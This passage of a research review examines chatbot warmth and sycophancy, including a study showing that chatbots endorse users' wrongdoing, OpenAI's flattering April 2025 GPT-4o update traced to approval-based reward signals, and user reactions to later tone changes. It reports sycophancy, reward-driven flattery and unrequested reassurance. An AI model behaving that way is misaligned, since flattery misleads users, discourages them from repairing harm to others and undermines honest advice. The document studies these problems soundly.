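*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider research, similarly judges the evidence that structured therapy chatbots reduce symptoms in the short term to be stronger than the evidence for claims about companion chatbots, but applicable only to structured therapy chatbots. It considers harms such as dependence to be documented for some groups of users, but their causal effect on the population to be still unmeasured.

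### Flattery and the unwritten apology

Comfort can also change how users treat other people. In the *Science* study *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did.

| Messages given to the models | Models' endorsement | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
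| 3,027 requests for advice | 48% higher than humans' | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom readers judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0%, because the researchers chose only such posts |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 47% | None given |

The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because it matches the average of the three rows and a relative increase can't be calculated from a baseline of zero. The figure also depends on the researchers' choice of material, since two of the three collections consist of cases where endorsement is likely to be wrong. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, which companies have since replaced.

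The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had blamed the person in their position, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed participants' answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

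| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone also varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated author also varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends could mean apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% of these letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain their effect.

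In the first experiment, half of the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like. This difference in tone had no significant effect on people's judgement of the conflict or their willingness to repair it. Agreement did harm in either tone, so a developer can't solve the problem by making a flattering chatbot sound more clinical. A warm reply need not cause the problem, provided that training for warmth hasn't also made the model more likely to agree with users, as it sometimes does.

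Believing that an AI wrote the reply didn't protect people from its influence either. In the second experiment, this belief lowered their trust in the reply, but the reply swayed them just as much.

None of the experiments included a neutral reply. When Cheng and colleagues tried one, people tended to read it as approval. The gap between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and either could account for most of it. In the live chats, some participants may also have been right about their conflict and had nothing to apologise for. The study measured intentions after one conversation, so it doesn't show whether people went on to damage their relationships.

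### What user approval leaves out

People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair", although it had only repeated their own view.

Users' preference for validating replies is a problem for any company that trains a chatbot on their approval. A user who has snapped at her sister may rate a reply that says she was standing up for herself above one that mentions her sister's feelings, and the sister does not rate either reply. Earlier research found only a weak general preference for validating replies in public collections of ratings, so ordinary training data may push models only modestly towards validation. The effect is probably stronger in the situations Cheng and colleagues studied, where users give one-sided accounts of personal conflicts.

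In the trial of steered models, approval depended on when participants were asked. The sociable models' lead in engagement was nearly three times as large after one conversation as after twenty. Developers usually collect preferences over short exchanges, so they would overestimate how much people will enjoy a very sociable model in the long run. Approval also depended on what participants were asked, since they never found the sociable models more helpful.

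But asking later wouldn't be enough, because the sociable models were still 4 points ahead after a month, even though their users' wellbeing was no better. A company that wanted to train for wellbeing would have to measure it, with questionnaires or records of what people did, and wait weeks for each result. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will give up a trait that brings users back, and propose that regulators require tests for sycophancy before a model is released.

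### Trials that vary empathy itself

A direct test would give distressed people the same advice with and without sympathetic wording, then follow them for several weeks. The closest attempt from 2026 is a very small study of exercise. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three coaching chatbots on GPT-4o that encouraged people to be more active. One was instructed not to express empathy, one responded with the model's usual sympathy, and one looked for remarks such as "I could have done better" and answered them as a health professional might. Thirteen people used all three over six weeks, with a reminder to check in every 48 hours.

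The participants had trouble telling the chatbots apart, and they often rated the unempathetic one as more engaging and useful. Yet their average step counts rose more with the more empathetic versions, and their intention to follow the advice grew faster. Empathy seems to have helped these people even though they barely noticed it, whereas people in the flattery experiments liked flattery that did them no good. With 13 participants, a few unusually active weeks could have produced the difference in steps, so the result justifies little more than running a larger trial.

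The kind of empathy a chatbot shows may also affect how distressed its users feel. *Chatting with an LLM-based AI elicits affective and cognitive processes* used system prompts to create an "empathic" chatbot and a "compassionate" one for lessons on sustainable development. People who talked to the empathic chatbot reported more distress (1.90 on average) than those who talked to the compassionate one (1.40) or were in the control group (1.52). The participants were learning about a troubling subject rather than seeking comfort, but if grieving people reacted the same way, that would be a reason to prefer replies that express care over replies that dwell on the feeling.

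## How have users reacted when companies changed a chatbot's warmth?

ChatGPT's users have complained both when it became colder and when it offered comfort they hadn't asked for. Between April 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered people, introduced a model that many users found cold, and toned down a later one that some found patronising. Unlike in a controlled experiment, each change altered several things at once, and the people who complained were not a random sample. But the changes affected people who had used a chatbot for months, which short laboratory studies can't reproduce.

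### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI announced "subtle changes to the way it responds", but according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

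OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the candid reply earns a higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the same scores give the flattering reply the higher reward, 0.75 to 0.65.

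This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, so they missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". The user trial couldn't have provided much reassurance because, like the new reward signal, it measured approval, and a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both.

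OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let personality problems block a release. In August, OpenAI added in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was working to measure whether ChatGPT was useful in the long term.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5 and back

The table shows the main changes to ChatGPT's tone over the following months, with dates from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

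| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, with four optional personalities |
| 12 August 2025 | GPT-4o returns for paying users |
| 15 August 2025 | OpenAI makes GPT-5 warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 arrives with new tone presets, including Friendly, Professional and Candid |
| 19 December 2025 | Users can set warmth and enthusiasm separately |
| 22 January 2026 | OpenAI makes GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational |
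| 10 February 2026 | OpenAI makes GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone" |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant cuts phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." |

When GPT-5 launched, most users lost access to GPT-4o. Writing the next day in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) described this loss as the biggest single complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI staff. OpenAI accepted that GPT-5 had come across as "too reserved and professional". It later made GPT-5 warmer by adding small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances, and said that sycophancy had not increased in its internal tests. Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting GPT-5 to be warmer but "not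 as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

Some of the anger at GPT-5 would have arisen even if it had been as warm as the model it replaced. The software that decides which model answers a message broke down on launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Some Reddit users also found the new model less competent. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a complaint that GPT-5 pretended to have read a user's story.

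The protesters could also have chosen "Listener", a warm personality available from the first day. Some may not have known about it. Others wanted GPT-4o itself, not another model with a similar tone.

### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or a source of comfort, and 13% described relying on it for tasks such as creative work. One user, whose chatbot was named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common such feelings were.

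Lai also argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were more likely to demand rights or a say in decisions (27.7%, against 14.9% of other posts), but not significantly more likely to express grief. The difference came largely from 31 posts that used the strongest language, such as "forced", and about half of these made such demands. Some association is likely anyway, because complaining about a lost choice is close in meaning to demanding one.

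People who used ChatGPT for emotional support seem to have felt the change more than others. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that emotional use featured in at least 406 of 1,332 complaints (30.5%) about GPT-5 on a Reddit forum in the week after its launch. It compares this with an estimate that such use makes up 1.8% of ChatGPT usage overall. The ratio between the two percentages doesn't measure how much more these users were affected, because one is a share of complaints and the other a share of conversations, and Reddit users aren't typical.

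Much of the protest was about OpenAI's conduct. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of posts by theme. About 8,800 posts were about OpenAI's response and trustworthiness, and 8,548 were about experiences with GPT-4o, each roughly 15% of the posts that could be classified.

It is less clear that GPT-5 was worse at empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, notes that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless" but that no published study had tested the claim. As its title suggests, the paper disputes that empathy changed. Clinicians had also judged OpenAI's October 2025 version of GPT-5 to give fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in sensitive conversations, so a reply that seems colder to a devoted user can still be better by a clinician's standards.

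### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said some paying users had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It also said that their feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

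That percentage understates how many people might have wanted the old model, because only paying users could select it. OpenAI didn't give the total behind the percentage, but 0.1% of the more than 700 million weekly users it had reported in September 2025 would be over 700,000 people. A new protest followed, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality, even though users could by then make it warmer.

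### "Stop. Take a breath."

While some users missed GPT-4o's warmth, others found that its successors comforted them for no reason. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins its reply, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user hadn't said they felt broken, so the reassurance itself raises that insulting possibility.

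Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that Reddit users felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT assumed they were panicking, and that an unspecified number cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could seem "overbearing" and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions, and said GPT-5.3 Instant would get to the point.

OpenAI's own example shows only a partial improvement. The new reply drops the opening line and its therapeutic phrasing is less obvious, but it still reassures the user with "You might not be the problem" and ends by calling their situation "Not a personal failure." It also flatters a user about whom the chatbot has little information by claiming that dating in the city is harder for "high-quality people".

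OpenAI hasn't explained where the phrasing came from. One guess, which fits the timing, is that it came from the company's October 2025 training on distress, which taught GPT-5 to use supportive and grounding language. If later models applied that language too widely, most people who received it would not have needed it, because only a small share of ChatGPT's users show signs of a crisis in any week.

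### Research on unwanted empathy

Studies of other chatbots have found the same division among users. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, people tried a chatbot that helps users rethink stressful situations. One participant wrote, "The whole mimicking empathy is annoying." Another found its message "kind" even though they knew it was automated.

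Unwanted warmth can also make information seem less reliable. *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* surveyed caregivers of children about chatbots that advise on infections. Warmth affected their satisfaction overall, but 18 caregivers rejected any empathetic language from an AI. They saw it as performative or manipulative, and it made the chatbot less credible to them.

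Empathy may be especially unwelcome when a chatbot is failing at its main task. *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* describes an experiment with Belgian adults. Expressions of empathy and respect for the user's choice lowered people's opinion of the chatbot when the conversation went badly, and made no significant difference otherwise. A person who has explained the same problem three times may take "I understand how frustrating this is" as proof that the chatbot doesn't understand them.

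What people want also depends on the request. Participants in *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of longer conversations with AI, were frustrated when they asked for facts and got advice. One wanted more empathy, but "in a more subtle way", with answers that adapted to the information or emotion they had shared. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) valued a chatbot that listened without immediately offering solutions. Whether advice is welcome could therefore vary between people, and for the same person over time.

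Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, propose judging a reply's empathy against how much the user wants, because too much can seem manipulative and too little can seem dismissive. EPITOME and similar scales can't detect excessive empathy, because they don't lower the score for "you're not broken" when the user hasn't asked for reassurance.

### Grief after a personality update

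For some users, a change in a chatbot's tone feels like losing someone. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, covering the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Their study was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* and is described in *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article (Boles, September 2026).

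Replika's February 2023 update abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. ChatGPT's update introduced GPT-5. The researchers classified each post by its attitude and main emotion, and looked for explicit mentions of loss and mental health.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
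| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users on both forums also expressed more sadness and anger about loss. They wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The stronger reaction on the Replika forum makes sense for an app that sells intimate relationships. But Replika also removed a specific feature, so comparing the two updates doesn't show the effect of warmth alone.

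The 15% in the last row covers only posts that already expressed this kind of loss, so it isn't the share of all posts that mentioned a mental health crisis, or of ChatGPT users who had one. The researchers counted words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", and didn't assess anyone clinically. The share of negative posts can also rise because unhappy people post more often, even if their number hasn't grown. And negative posts about ChatGPT include complaints about errors and the faulty launch.

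Still, the timing of the changes and the similar language on two forums make it likely that the updates upset some users badly. De Freitas worries that attachment to an AI leaves people exposed to a company's decisions, though he doesn't think attachment is a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of security. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that these users get no closure and that no platform has deliberately designed how such relationships end. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. These measures might soften a loss, but keeping an old model also preserves its faults. OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusions or emotional dependency.

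### Complaints, ratings and experiments

Complaints are a good way to find harms that a company didn't think to measure. Users exposed the sycophancy of the April 2025 update within a weekend. People also explain in their complaints why they are upset, which a company can't learn from a falling satisfaction score. But complaints don't show how many users agree. Users who were content with GPT-5, or relieved that it flattered them less, had little reason to campaign online.

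Satisfaction scores can cover far more people, including those who never post about ChatGPT. But they usually record an immediate reaction, and people often prefer advice that flatters them. Usage figures are also hard to interpret. People may keep using a chatbot because it helps them, because they are attached to it, or because switching is inconvenient.

Experiments can isolate the effect of warmth. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sociable models lost some of their appeal while participants grew more attached to them. This could help explain why OpenAI's short trial of the April update went well and why some people later grieved for a model. But a four-week trial can't show what happens when someone loses a chatbot they have confided in for a year. A company could find out by switching a random half of willing users to a new model a few weeks before the rest and comparing the two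 groups' wellbeing.

### Does adjustable tone settle the disagreement?

After the April rollback, OpenAI argued that a single default couldn't suit 500 million people. Letting users choose how much sympathy a chatbot expresses is a sensible answer, because some people like it and others find it annoying from a machine. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who already do this themselves, by writing instructions to preserve a companion's manner after an update or by moving the companion to another platform.

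Since November 2025, a change to ChatGPT's personality setting has applied to all of a user's chats, but the same person may want a brisk answer about a spreadsheet in the morning and comfort about a bereavement that night. The model still has to infer which tone suits each conversation.

The warmth control may not protect accuracy either. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, a spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy "come from different behaviors in the model", so the company could train and test them independently (Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*). Three months earlier, OpenAI had called warmth without sycophancy "an ongoing research challenge". The earlier statement fits the evidence better, because instructions to be warm have made some models less accurate, although careful prompts can avoid much of that loss. The release notes for the warmth control don't include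 how often ChatGPT makes mistakes or gives in to users at each setting, so users who ask for more warmth can't tell whether they will also get less candour.
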